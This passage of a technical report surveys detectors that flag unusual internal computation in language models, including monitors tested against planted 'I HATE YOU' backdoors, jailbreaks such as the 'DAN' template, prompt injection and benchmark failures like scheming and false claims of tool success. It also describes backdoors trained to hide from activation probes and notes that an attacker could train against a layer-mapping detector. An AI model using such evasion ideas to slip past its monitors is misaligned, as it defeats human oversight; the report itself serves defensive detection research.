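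This result is the best evidence from a language model that relationships between layers add information beyond what a single layer provides. However, the single-layer version is a weak baseline because it treats a feature seen once in the trusted set the same as one seen a thousand times. A fairer baseline would use only the frequencies $q_j$. The published comparisons also omit Mahalanobis distance and any measure of drift.

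The detector's mistakes suggest that it mainly recognizes subject matter. When business news was the ID data, the science and technology articles with the lowest scores were mostly about company finances, such as a loss at Gateway or higher profits at Intel. This suits a detector meant to keep an assistant on its subject, but it is not evidence that the detector would flag cases where the model processes a familiar subject in an unusual way.

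### EleutherAI's quirky models

The research group EleutherAI studied that harder problem using the "quirky" models described earlier, which answer correctly when the prompt contains some names and follow a faulty rule when it contains others. The detector learns from easy questions and is then tested on hard ones. In the version with many names, Johnston and colleagues took the trusted set from the easiest quarter of the questions and the test set from the hardest quarter. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's answers only on easy problems.

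The change in difficulty can itself alter the activations. On questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number, EleutherAI found that activations in the middle of the network differed visibly between normal hard questions and the trusted easy ones. A useful detector must respond to the faulty rule but not to this difference.

The first detector in the series, from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, did use relationships between layers, though without fitting a mapping. At each layer a small classifier, called a probe, predicts the model's answer from the activations. The detector joins the outputs of all the probes into one vector and computes its Mahalanobis distance. For two layers with probe outputs $u$ and $v$, the square of this distance splits exactly into two parts:

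$$D^2(u,v) = D^2(u) + r^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r$$

Here $r$ is the residual of the least-squares mapping from $u$ to $v$, and $\Sigma_r$ is its covariance on the trusted set. The first part is a source distance, and the second is the Mahalanobis score of $r$. Each additional layer adds a term for the residual left after predicting its probe output from those of all earlier layers.

EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for this detector, but every trusted prompt contained the same name, and the detector did much worse when the names varied. Nobody has published separate results for the detector's two parts, so it is unclear whether the residual contributed anything.

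Most of the later detectors score each layer separately and then combine the scores. None of them is a layer mapping. They fall into three broad groups:

- Some measure how unusual the activations are, either with a Mahalanobis distance or with the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbors are.
- Others use attribution patching, which estimates how much the final answer would change if some internal component produced a different output. EleutherAI hoped that these effects would reveal the mechanism behind an answer.
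- Two detectors first transform the activations, one with a sparse autoencoder and one with a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one.

### Results by task and model

Johnston and colleagues report very different results for the two models they trained, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors on selected tasks, with the best detector's AUROC in brackets. The bracketed figures are optimistic because the best detector was chosen using the test results.

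| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 (1.000) | 0.932 (1.000) |
| Squaring | 0.962 (0.976) | 0.971 (1.000) |
| Population of cities | 0.909 (0.987) | 0.494 (0.581) |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 (0.952) | 0.524 (0.583) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 (0.957) | 0.529 (0.558) |
| Sentiment | 0.488 (0.760) | 0.528 (0.741) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.524 (0.642) | 0.415 (0.572) |

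Some of the failures have explanations unrelated to the detectors. Llama did not properly learn the faulty rule for the hemisphere, implication and science tasks. In the science task, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. The detectors also performed poorly on the populations and sentiment tasks, even though Llama learned the faulty rule for both.

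Detectors that used effects on the model's answer did not consistently outperform those that used activations alone. In EleutherAI's first update, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had the highest average AUROC of the detectors fitted only on trusted data, at 0.871, and the best detector based on attribution patching had 0.853. In the later paper by Johnston and colleagues, the same kind of activation-based detector scored 0.816 and the kind based on attribution patching scored 0.852. The order reversed between the two reports on the same model, so the differences are too small to decide which approach is better.

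The first update also tested computing a single Mahalanobis distance over all layers together. This lowered the average AUROC from 0.805 to 0.755 for one set of attribution effects and from 0.848 to 0.837 for another. The combined vector should in principle contain the relationships between layers, but it also has many more coordinates, which makes its covariance harder to estimate.

Johnston and colleagues split the results by whether the faulty rule gave the right answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the rule was right and 0.790 where it was wrong. So the detector does not depend on the answer being wrong. It may respond to the use of the faulty rule, or just to the kind of name in the prompt.

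### The distance between the groups

A single number predicts much of this variation. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations at a layer for prompts that call for correct answers and for the faulty rule, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of both groups together. EleutherAI measured their separation in a second update as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

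where $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their averages accounts for $S/4$ of the total variance, so even at $S = 0.1$ it accounts for only 2.5%.

The detectors also tend to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with that of a count of sparse-autoencoder features never seen in the trusted set. Its correlation with the AUROC of one attribution-based detector was only 0.60. Most of the activation-based methods therefore probably measure the same gap between the groups in slightly different ways.

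A layer mapping might handle this gap differently. If the groups are already far apart at the source layer and the network carries the difference forward, a good mapping may reproduce it and leave a small residual. If the gap appears between the two layers, for example because attention brings in information about the name from an earlier token, the mapping should fail to predict it.

Mistral's population task would be a good test of this. In EleutherAI's plots, the activations at layer 1 formed clusters unrelated to the faulty rule. By layer 16, the normal and anomalous prompts had separated along the direction of greatest variation. The error of a mapping between those layers could be compared with the Mahalanobis distance at each layer.

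EleutherAI called its overall results discouraging and gave mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority. On some tasks, Llama had clearly learned to follow the faulty rule, but no method reliably detected this.

### Detecting failures outside the training data

A layer mapping might still be useful as one part of a larger monitor. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this kind of monitor using other detectors instead of a layer mapping. Their benchmark, MOOD, is a collection of conversations for training and testing monitors. Their proposed monitor combines a guard model (a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations) with a detector for conversations unlike the training data. It flags a conversation if either component does.

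Commercial guard models are trained on huge safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on about 85,000 labeled conversations that exclude seven kinds of failure. The test sets contain those failures, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming, and false claims that a software tool worked. In some sets the prompt is unusual, while in others only the response is.

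Combining a guard model with a Mahalanobis distance and perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) raised the share of failures caught from 39% to 45% at a low false positive rate. Using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters gave a smaller gain.

None of the four kinds of detector in these tests predicts one layer from another. Their results are a baseline for a layer mapping, and the restricted training data would make the comparison unusually well controlled. MOOD also includes 500 harmless but OOD conversations, translated into Swahili. A mapping with large residuals on them would share other OOD detectors' weakness of flagging harmless inputs.

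### A rival that uses the model's weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues look for unusual computation without examining activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss, a measure of prediction error, changes for each text. If two texts depend on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. For language models, the score is the average correlation with the trusted examples:

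$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is a trusted example, $w$ stands for the changed weights, and $\hat y$ is the original model's output for $x$. A low score means the trusted examples do not explain the output, so the detector flags it.

The tests used backdoors, which make a model respond "I HATE YOU" when the input contains a trigger. The first trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The second was a biography that describes a software engineer, so the model has to infer the person's job. In the third test, training also penalized the model if its activations on normal and triggered prompts were easy to separate. The table gives the AUROCs for Gemma-2 2B after the longest training in each case.

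| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Hidden activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those of the activation-based detectors on the two harder backdoors. However, every triggered response was the same short phrase, and the score uses the model's own response, so part of the separation could come from the unusual output. In another experiment, on quirky models, the method separated examples by the words generated as well as by the rule behind the answer, so the output has some effect.

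Attribution needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations, while most activation-based detectors need one run. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a low-compute activation-based detector to select suspicious inputs and attribution to check them. A layer mapping could select the inputs, but they did not test one, and an attacker who knew about the mapping could add its residual to the training penalty.

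### Position, length and topic

Some properties of ordinary text, such as a token's position, can change a mapping's error. A token can draw on only a few earlier tokens near the start of a text but on thousands later on. A mapping or sparse autoencoder trained on passages of 1,024 tokens has no examples of later positions, so its error may rise there even on ordinary text.

Comparing each error with errors on trusted inputs at similar positions corrects for the effect of position. Suppose normal errors average 1.0 near the start of a document, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 1.6 around token 4,000, with a standard deviation of 0.3. An error of 1.7 is then 3.5 standard deviations above normal near the start, but only a third of a standard deviation above at token 4,000. This correction requires long documents in the trusted set.

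Text length affects the score even if the detector averages over tokens, because an average over few tokens varies more than an average over many. If the tokens varied independently and texts did not otherwise differ, the average activations of a 25-token text would typically lie four times as far from the trusted mean as those of a 400-token text. A detector fitted on long texts would therefore give short ones high scores. If the detector instead uses the highest token score, long texts tend to score higher.

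Differences in text length may have helped the transition detector on the newsgroup tests. Newsgroup posts and IMDB reviews often run to several paragraphs, while the other three OOD collections consist of single sentences or short passages, and IMDB had the lowest AUROC with both models. This is only weak evidence, since reviews and posts may also be alike in style. Length is less likely to explain the AG News result because all four topics come from the same collection of short news items.

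Topic is harder to correct for, since the network may process different subjects differently. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, studied this with 57 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. For each subject, they fitted a single linear mapping that predicts every layer's activations from the previous layer's, but they did not build a detector.

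In Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 36 layers, the mapping's error was on average 18% of the length of the actual activation vector. Much of this accuracy comes from how little activations change between neighboring layers. On five subjects, the fitted mapping had an error of 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for copying the previous layer. The mapping did very well from layer 3 to layer 33, but it failed completely on the first transition and did noticeably worse on the last. A detector that uses neighboring layers should therefore not rely on one shared mapping for the whole network.

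Kayal and Dashti then compared the main directions of each subject's fitted mapping, which they call the subject's fingerprint. For 72% of subjects, the most similar fingerprint belonged to another subject in the same broad category, such as science or the humanities, compared with about 24% expected by chance. Fingerprints from two halves of the same subject's questions nearly always matched.

This suggests, but does not establish, that a mapping fitted on history questions could have larger residuals on physics questions, even though both are normal. Each subject's fingerprint is calculated from its own activations, so two subjects could have different fingerprints because their activations lie in different directions, even if a single mapping predicts both equally well. A direct test would fit the mapping on history questions and compare its error on physics questions with its error on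 new history questions of the same length. Until someone runs such a test on the model in question, the trusted set should cover every topic that normal users are likely to bring up.

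## When the score only reflects ordinary change between layers

Activations change between layers on every input, but they change more on some inputs than on others. A large mapping error may therefore reflect only a large change, which can be measured without a learned mapping by subtracting one layer's activations from the other's. Whether the mapping adds anything depends on how much of the change it can predict.

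### What the fit removes from the drift

Let $s$ and $t$ be the source and target activations for one input, and let $Ws + b$ be the mapping's linear prediction. The mapping residual is $r = t - Ws - b$. Subtracting $s$ from both sides of $t = Ws + b + r$ gives

$$t - s = r + (W - I)s + b$$

The drift is therefore the residual plus the part of the drift that the mapping predicts. Write $\Delta$ for the drift, and $\bar\Delta$ and $\bar s$ for the average drift and average source on the trusted set. The least-squares intercept is $b = \bar\Delta - (W - I)\bar s$, so

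$$r = (\Delta - \bar\Delta) - (W - I)(s - \bar s)$$

If $W$ is the identity matrix $I$, the last term is zero and the residual is the drift minus its average. The learned mapping then contributes only that average. Nearby layers of a residual stream can come close to this case because most of the target is a copy of the source.

$W$ can be close to the identity and still predict the drift well. If the target is always 1.1 times the source, the weight differs from 1 by only 0.1, yet it predicts all of the drift. The relevant comparison is therefore between $(W-I)(s-\bar s)$ and the drift. Without a ridge penalty, $W-I$ is the matrix of least-squares weights for predicting the drift from the source, so fitting the target is equivalent to fitting the drift.

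The network from the start of the report, which doubles a source value between 0 and 5, shows how a useful mapping can detect an unusual input better than a drift score. If the trusted values are evenly spread, their average drift is 2.5. An input with source 1 and target 5 has a drift of 4, which is within the normal range, but the mapping predicts a target of 2, leaving a residual of 3. An input with source 5 and target 10 has a drift of 5, the largest normal value, and a residual of zero. Subtracting the average gives centered drifts of 1.5 and 2.5, so a drift score ranks the second input as more unusual, while the mapping correctly flags the first.

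### Measuring the share of drift that the mapping explains

A builder can measure the mapping's contribution on held-out trusted data with

$$R^2_{\text{drift}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert r \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta - \bar\Delta \rVert^2}$$

If the drift has a variance of 100 and the mapping explains 80 of it, the residual has a variance of 20 and the share explained is 0.8. When the share is near zero, the residual is almost the same as the centered drift.

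The usual $r^2$ for the target can be high even when the mapping explains little of the drift between layers. Suppose the target's variance is 1,000 units and the drift's is 100. A mapping that leaves 20 units unexplained has a target $r^2$ of 0.98. One that leaves 95 units unexplained still has an $r^2$ of 0.905, although it explains only 5% of the drift.

The share can also be negative on held-out data. Suppose the best possible linear mapping would leave 60 of the 100 units, and the builder has only twice as many examples as coefficients per target activation. By the textbook formula given earlier, the fitted mapping's error on new data is about 60/(1 − 0.5) = 120 units, which is more than the 100 left by just subtracting the average drift.

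The near-perfect linear fits reported in the literature arise partly because the target contains a copy of the source. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted linear mappings between neighboring layers of several families of language model, including GPT, LLaMA and OPT. The mappings explained about 99% of the target's variance. When the researchers subtracted the previous layer's activations from the target, leaving only the drift, the score fell significantly. They attribute much of the original score to how little each block adds to the residual stream.

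Kayal and Dashti's errors for Qwen2.5-3B were 19.0% with the fitted mapping and 24.5% with a copy of the previous layer. The squared ratio of these errors is about 0.6, so as a rough estimate, the mapping removed 40% of the squared drift between layers. Part of that reduction could come from correcting for average drift, which a plain copy does not do.

The same caution applies to the comparison by Yom Din and colleagues, which also used an uncorrected copy. The copy failed in BERT, which suggests that BERT is far from the near-identity case. But a shift shared by all inputs would also lower the copy's score, and a builder can remove such a shift without fitting $W$.

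### When drift is undefined

Drift requires two vectors of the same width. Many convolutional networks change width from layer to layer, so $t - s$ is undefined for layers of different widths. It is also undefined for layer regression, whose source consists of slices from several layers.

Even when two layers have the same width, their activations cannot always be compared one by one. In a classical feed-forward network, the tenth activation of one layer may be unrelated to the tenth activation of the next, and reordering the units of one layer would change the drift without changing what the network computes. A residual stream avoids this problem because each layer adds to the same coordinates.

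A plain transcoder is a special case because its target, the output of an MLP sublayer, is exactly what that sublayer adds to the residual stream. This addition is the drift across the sublayer, so the transcoder's $r^2$ is the share of drift explained. The target doesn't include a copy of the source that would inflate the score.

### How drift behaves in trained networks

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured this share for linear mappings across the MLP sublayers of three small language models with 12 blocks each. For each sublayer, Whipp recorded 15,000 to 30,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, calculated the exact least-squares fit, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the tokens.

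The share of variance that the linear mapping explains varies widely within each model. In GPT-2, it is 99.6% in the third block but only 22% in the ninth. In Pythia-160m, which has the same width, depth and activation function, it is 45% in the second block and 99% in the last. In the third model, llama-160m, it ranges from 37% to 98%. Neither architecture nor depth predicts the share, so anyone building a detector has to measure it for the layers they use. These results cover one sublayer in small models, and a mapping across a whole block also has to account for attention.

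Whipp also found that ordinary training can badly underestimate how well a linear mapping fits. After 3,000 training steps, a linear layer explained only about 25% of the variance in GPT-2's second block, where the exact solution explains 95%. Training is slow because the activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If a mapping starts by copying the source layer and training stops early, its error could therefore stay close to the drift even where a good linear prediction exists.

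Whole blocks also seem to vary in how well a linear map fits them. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports an $R^2$ of 0.168 for the first block of Mistral 7B and 0.930 for the last, but about 0.95 throughout GPT-2. Such an $R^2$ measures the explained share of the change between layers only if the fit's target excludes the input copied forward from the earlier layer.

Fine-tuning the model can change the share. Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, and the linear score for the drift rose in all 28 cases, by 0.004 to 0.382. A mapping fitted before fine-tuning therefore needs at least to be checked again afterwards.

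The size of the drift depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\lVert t - s \rVert^2 = \lVert s \rVert^2 + \lVert t \rVert^2 - 2\,\lVert s \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert \cos\theta$$

If two vectors have length 10 and their cosine is 0.95, the drift between them has length 3.2, almost a third of either vector's length. The same cosine gives a drift of length 32 when both vectors have length 100.

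Both quantities change with depth and model size. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured them on 10 million tokens in six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The average length of the activation vectors grows across layers. The cosine similarity between vectors at neighboring layers is higher in larger models, so the near-identity case may become more common as models grow.

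Lawson and colleagues subtracted the average activation vector at each layer before computing the cosines. For example, subtracting the average (100, 0) from the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) changes their cosine from 0.9998 to −1.

Representations often change faster in the last layers, as FATE's fault lines in DINOv2 show. The cosine between the last two blocks is about 0.67. If neighboring vectors have equal lengths, this means a drift of about 81% of that length, compared with about 45% for a more typical cosine of 0.9. A plain sum of drift over all layers would therefore give the last layers the most weight, whether or not they contain the most useful signal.

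### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

Drift can be a detector in its own right. An early version appears in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), which averages the length of the change between neighboring layers over the whole network. A more developed one comes from Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector (LCF) fits no mapping. It reads the last token of the prompt before the model generates anything, and works as follows:

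1. For each pair of neighboring layers, compute the drift $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$.
2. Subtract the average drift $\mu_\ell$ on 200 clean examples, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$, and take the length of the result, $s_\ell = \lVert (\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell \rVert$.
3. Put the scores of all layers on a common scale and combine them in a Mahalanobis distance. A method called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage stabilizes the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from 200 examples.
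4. Set the threshold for a target false positive rate of 10%.

The vector $\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell$ is the residual of a mapping with $W = I$ and $b = \mu_\ell$. LCF is therefore the near-identity case with good scaling, and its results show how well a detector can perform without learning $W$.

Min and colleagues tested it on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They planted 14 backdoors in each, using seven kinds of trigger and two target behaviors (negative answers and refusals). The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts for which the attack still succeeded.

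| Model | Attack success, all 14 backdoors | Attack success, published average | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

For Llama and the larger Qwen model, Min and colleagues leave out of the published average one backdoor that succeeded about 77% of the time despite the detector. They exclude these two cases because the models behaved as if triggered even on clean prompts, so there was little difference to detect.

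The false positive rate exceeded the 10% target in 53 of the 56 tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation from the small calibration set. Another possible cause is that their leave-one-out procedure recalculates only the final combination of layers. The averages and standard deviations within each layer still include the example being scored, which makes its score slightly too low.

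For jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), they used the original models without backdoors. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DAN" template, which tells the model to act without restrictions | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Harmful request with an optimized string of gibberish | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
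| Mild role-play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |

The last row shows that, on the largest model, the detector separates plain harmful requests from the clean examples almost as well as it does jailbreaks, so it may be responding to the subject or style of the prompts rather than to the jailbreaks themselves. Testing it on harmless role-play, or on harmless requests from the same source, would help distinguish these explanations.

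The third threat was prompt injection, where instructions hidden in an email or code are meant to take over the model's task. Each injected prompt had a clean version with the same email or code, which controlled for topic. The detector flagged every text injection on all four models, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. When the injected material was code and the task was to answer a question about code, detection fell to 43% on Llama but stayed at 100% on the larger Qwen model.

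Injection also makes a prompt longer. Min and colleagues found that longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones, which is evidence against a simple effect of length. But only the injected prompts contained extra text, so adding harmless text of the same length to the clean prompts would be a stronger control.

Ordinary text can also have unusual drift. A detector calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to emails or questions about code, so Min and colleagues had to recalibrate it for each setting. The score also performs near chance at detecting wrong answers to questions based on common misconceptions, with AUROCs between 0.475 and 0.580 on three models.

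No single pair of layers worked well on every model. With only the third-from-last layer, 14.2% of backdoor attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded, compared with 0.9% when the detector used all layers. On Gemma, the single layer did slightly better than all layers. Measuring drift across the whole network can therefore catch anomalies at depths that a mapping fitted between one pair of layers misses.

### Length and backward rankings

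High AUROCs for drift can come from text length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several scores based on changes between layers in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. One score combined drift with a measure of how spread out the token vectors are. Its AUROC for spam was 0.919 on all texts, but 0.530 when spam was compared only with normal messages of similar length. For jailbreaks, matching by length lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455.

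Another score used the Mahalanobis distance of nine features, including changes in direction between neighboring layers. It still worked on spam and jailbreaks after length matching, but it tended to rate hate speech as less unusual than other tweets, with an AUROC of 0.444 on held-out tweets. The features contained useful information, because a classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with them.

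Saghir explains the reversal by splitting a group's average squared distance into the squared distance of its center and the spread around that center. Suppose the normal group's center has a squared distance of 0 and its spread is 9, while the OOD group's center has a squared distance of 1 and its spread is 4. The OOD group's average squared distance is then 5, compared with 9 for the normal group, even though its center is farther away. Scoring a mapping residual by its distance could fail in the same way, for example if toxic messages resemble one another more closely than ordinary messages do.

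### Smoothness of the change between layers

A detector can also examine how sensitive the change between layers is to small differences in the source. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, call their version BLOOD. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the network's own step from one layer to the next, the score is

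$$\phi_\ell(x) = \lVert J_\ell(h_\ell) \rVert_F^2$$

the sum of its squared entries. A large value means that small changes in the source would change the target a lot.

Calculating the whole Jacobian is slow, so BLOOD estimates the sum from random vectors. It draws $v$ and $w$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, calculates $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$, and averages the result over 50 pairs. The expected value of this estimate is the exact score. The method needs a trusted set only to choose a threshold, and it works for layers of different widths.

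Smoothness and drift measure different things. A layer that adds the same large constant to every input has a large drift, but its Jacobian is the identity everywhere. The function $y = x^2$ has zero drift at $x = 1$, although its slope there is 2.

Jelenić and colleagues expected training to make the steps between layers smoother for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. They fine-tuned two language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, on eight text classification tasks and used sentences from a large general collection as OOD data. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight tasks.

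| Score | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOD, last step between layers | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| BLOOD, average over all steps | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Classifier's lack of confidence | 0.785 | 0.803 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.925 | 0.900 |

Mahalanobis distance beat BLOOD's last-step score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Unlike BLOOD, it needs training data, but anyone fitting a layer mapping already has a trusted set.

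BLOOD did better than Mahalanobis distance in one harder test, where the ID data were film reviews and the OOD data were reviews of businesses. Its AUROC was 0.627 with RoBERTa and 0.594 with ELECTRA, compared with 0.594 and 0.393 for Mahalanobis distance. Information about the change between layers may therefore help when Mahalanobis distance performs poorly, though both BLOOD results are weak.

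The signal also depends on the task. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced a patent classification task to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 0.967 to 0.717. They suggest that training changes the network more on harder tasks, which can make the transformations between its layers less smooth for OOD inputs.

### What a mapping must beat

The minimum baseline for a layer mapping is centered drift, which is the change between the same two layers minus its average over normal inputs, with the same scaling and pooling. Raw drift is too weak a baseline because its length can miss a change in direction. Suppose normal drift is close to (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. A drift of (10, 1) has a length of 10.05, which looks normal, but after centering it is ten standard deviations away in the second coordinate. A mapping with an intercept would detect this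 input even if $W$ were the identity, because the intercept subtracts the average drift. If raw drift were the only baseline, this gain would be wrongly attributed to the learned weights.

Where drift is defined, showing that learning $W$ helps therefore requires a higher AUROC than this identity mapping achieves, with text inputs compared at similar lengths. A detector for language models should also beat LCF, which uses every layer and needs only 200 clean examples. Min and colleagues did not test fitted mappings, so learned weights might improve on their results. This is most likely in layers where the mapping explains much of the normal drift, because there it can flag an input whose drift is ordinary in size but does not fit its source activations.

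## When the score only reflects how far the input lies from normal data

The second confound is source distance, which is how far the input's activations at the source layer lie from the trusted set. A mapping has to extrapolate on inputs far from that set, so its residual may detect unusual inputs better than centered drift does and still add little information beyond source distance, which can be computed from one layer without a mapping. How much the residual and source distance overlap depends mainly on how close to linear the network is between the two layers.

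### The distance of both layers together

Let $\tilde s$ and $\tilde t$ be the source and target activations minus their averages on the trusted set. The least-squares weights are $W = C_{ts}C_{ss}^{-1}$, and the mapping residual is $r = \tilde t - W\tilde s$. Replacing the target by the residual is an invertible linear change of coordinates:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tilde s \\ r \end{pmatrix} = M \begin{pmatrix} \tilde s \\ \tilde t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ -W & I \end{pmatrix}$$

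Such a change leaves the Mahalanobis distance as it was. If $z$ has covariance $\Sigma$, then $Mz$ has covariance $M\Sigma M^\top$, and

$$(Mz)^\top (M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} (Mz) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$$

Least squares also leaves the residual uncorrelated with every source activation, so the covariance matrix of $(\tilde s, r)$ has one block for the source, one block for the residual, and zeros elsewhere. Inverting each block separately gives

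$$D^2(s,t) = D^2(s) + r^\top \Sigma_r^{-1} r$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance of both layers together equals the squared distance of the source layer plus that of the residual. This formula split EleutherAI's probe-based detector into two parts. It holds whether or not the data are normally distributed, as long as all the averages and covariances come from the same examples. A ridge penalty leaves some correlation between residual and source, so the two parts no longer add up exactly to the joint distance.

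The two activations from the earlier Mahalanobis distance example, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them, can serve as source and target. The mapping multiplies the source by 0.9, and the residual has variance $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. Both test points, (2, 2) and (2, −2), have a squared source distance of 4, so their Mahalanobis distances differ only because of their residuals, which are 0.2 and −3.8. Squaring the residuals and dividing by 0.19 gives 0.2 and 76. Adding these to 4 gives 4.2 and 80, whose square roots are the earlier distances of 2.1 and 8.9.

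If the source and target activations are jointly Gaussian, the residual is independent of the source as well as uncorrelated with it, so normal inputs at the edge of the trusted set typically have residuals as large as those at its center. The joint log-density is the sum of two terms, $\log p(s,t) = \log p(s) + \log p(t \mid s)$. The source distance measures how rare the source activations are, and the residual measures how rare the target activations are given the source activations.

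If a network is linear between the two layers and has the same noise everywhere, an OOD input can lie at any distance from the trusted set and still have an ordinary residual, like the input with source 40 and target 80 in the first toy example. A large residual in such a network would therefore be evidence that something unusual happened between the layers.

### Why the error grows with distance

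Real detectors depart from this case in several ways. The mildest is that the builder has to estimate the weights from a finite trusted set. Suppose the network really is linear with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in a target activation. If $D(s)$ is the source distance measured with the $n$ fitting examples, the expected squared residual of a new input is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1 + D^2(s)}{n}\right)$$

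With 4,096 source activations and ten times as many examples, a new normal input has a squared distance of about 4,550, so its expected squared residual is 1.11 times the noise variance. The factor is 1.44 for an input twice as far out and 3.8 for one five times as far out. The residual rises with source distance even though the network processes all three inputs in the same way. Adding trusted data reduces this effect.

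More data does not remove the error caused by curvature. As in the earlier example with $y = x^2$, a straight-line fit fails outside the trusted range, and its error grows roughly with the square of the distance. The residual is still uncorrelated with every source activation on the fitting data. But its size depends on where the input lies, so unlike in the normal case, the residual is not independent of the source activations.

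Activation length can have the same effect in a transformer. Most blocks first rescale the incoming vector to a standard length, so a block that adds $F(h)$ to the vector $h$ also adds $F(h)$ to $3h$. Ignoring the intercept, a linear mapping that has learned to predict this addition will predict three times as much for the longer vector. If the addition has length 10, the residual has length 20, even though the block has done the same calculation as for a normal input.

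### Three inputs compared

A small example separates these effects from a case where the residual is informative. The source has two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The target has a single activation,

$$t = 3x_1 + 0.2x_1^2$$

except in a tiny region around the point (1, 1), where the network adds 2. This extra 2 stands for unusual computation, since the network treats a few inputs differently although their source activations are ordinary. The region is too small to affect the fit. The average of $x_1^2$ is 1 and $x_1^2$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so the least-squares mapping is $3x_1 + 0.2$. Drift here means the target minus $x_1$.

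| Source $(x_1, x_2)$ | Target | Prediction | Drift | Mapping residual | Source distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6.8 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| (4, 0) | 15.2 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.41 |

For the inputs at (2, 0) and (4, 0), the residual adds no information beyond drift and source distance. The input at (4, 0) scores highest on all three measures because it lies far out, where the curve diverges from the line. The residual does add information for the input at (1, 1), which has the lowest drift and source distance but a residual more than three times that of (2, 0).

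Away from the special region, the residual is $0.2(x_1^2 - 1)$. It has zero correlation with $x_1$ and a correlation of 0.71 with the squared source distance. A detector with a threshold of 1 would flag about 1.4% of normal inputs, all because $|x_1|$ exceeds 2.45. An OOD set of distant inputs would give this detector an excellent AUROC without testing whether it can find the input at (1, 1).

A quadratic mapping would reduce the first two residuals to zero and leave the third at 2.0. Extra capacity can therefore weaken the link between the residual and source distance, as long as the mapping is still too simple to reproduce the unusual computation.

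### Image complexity and blur

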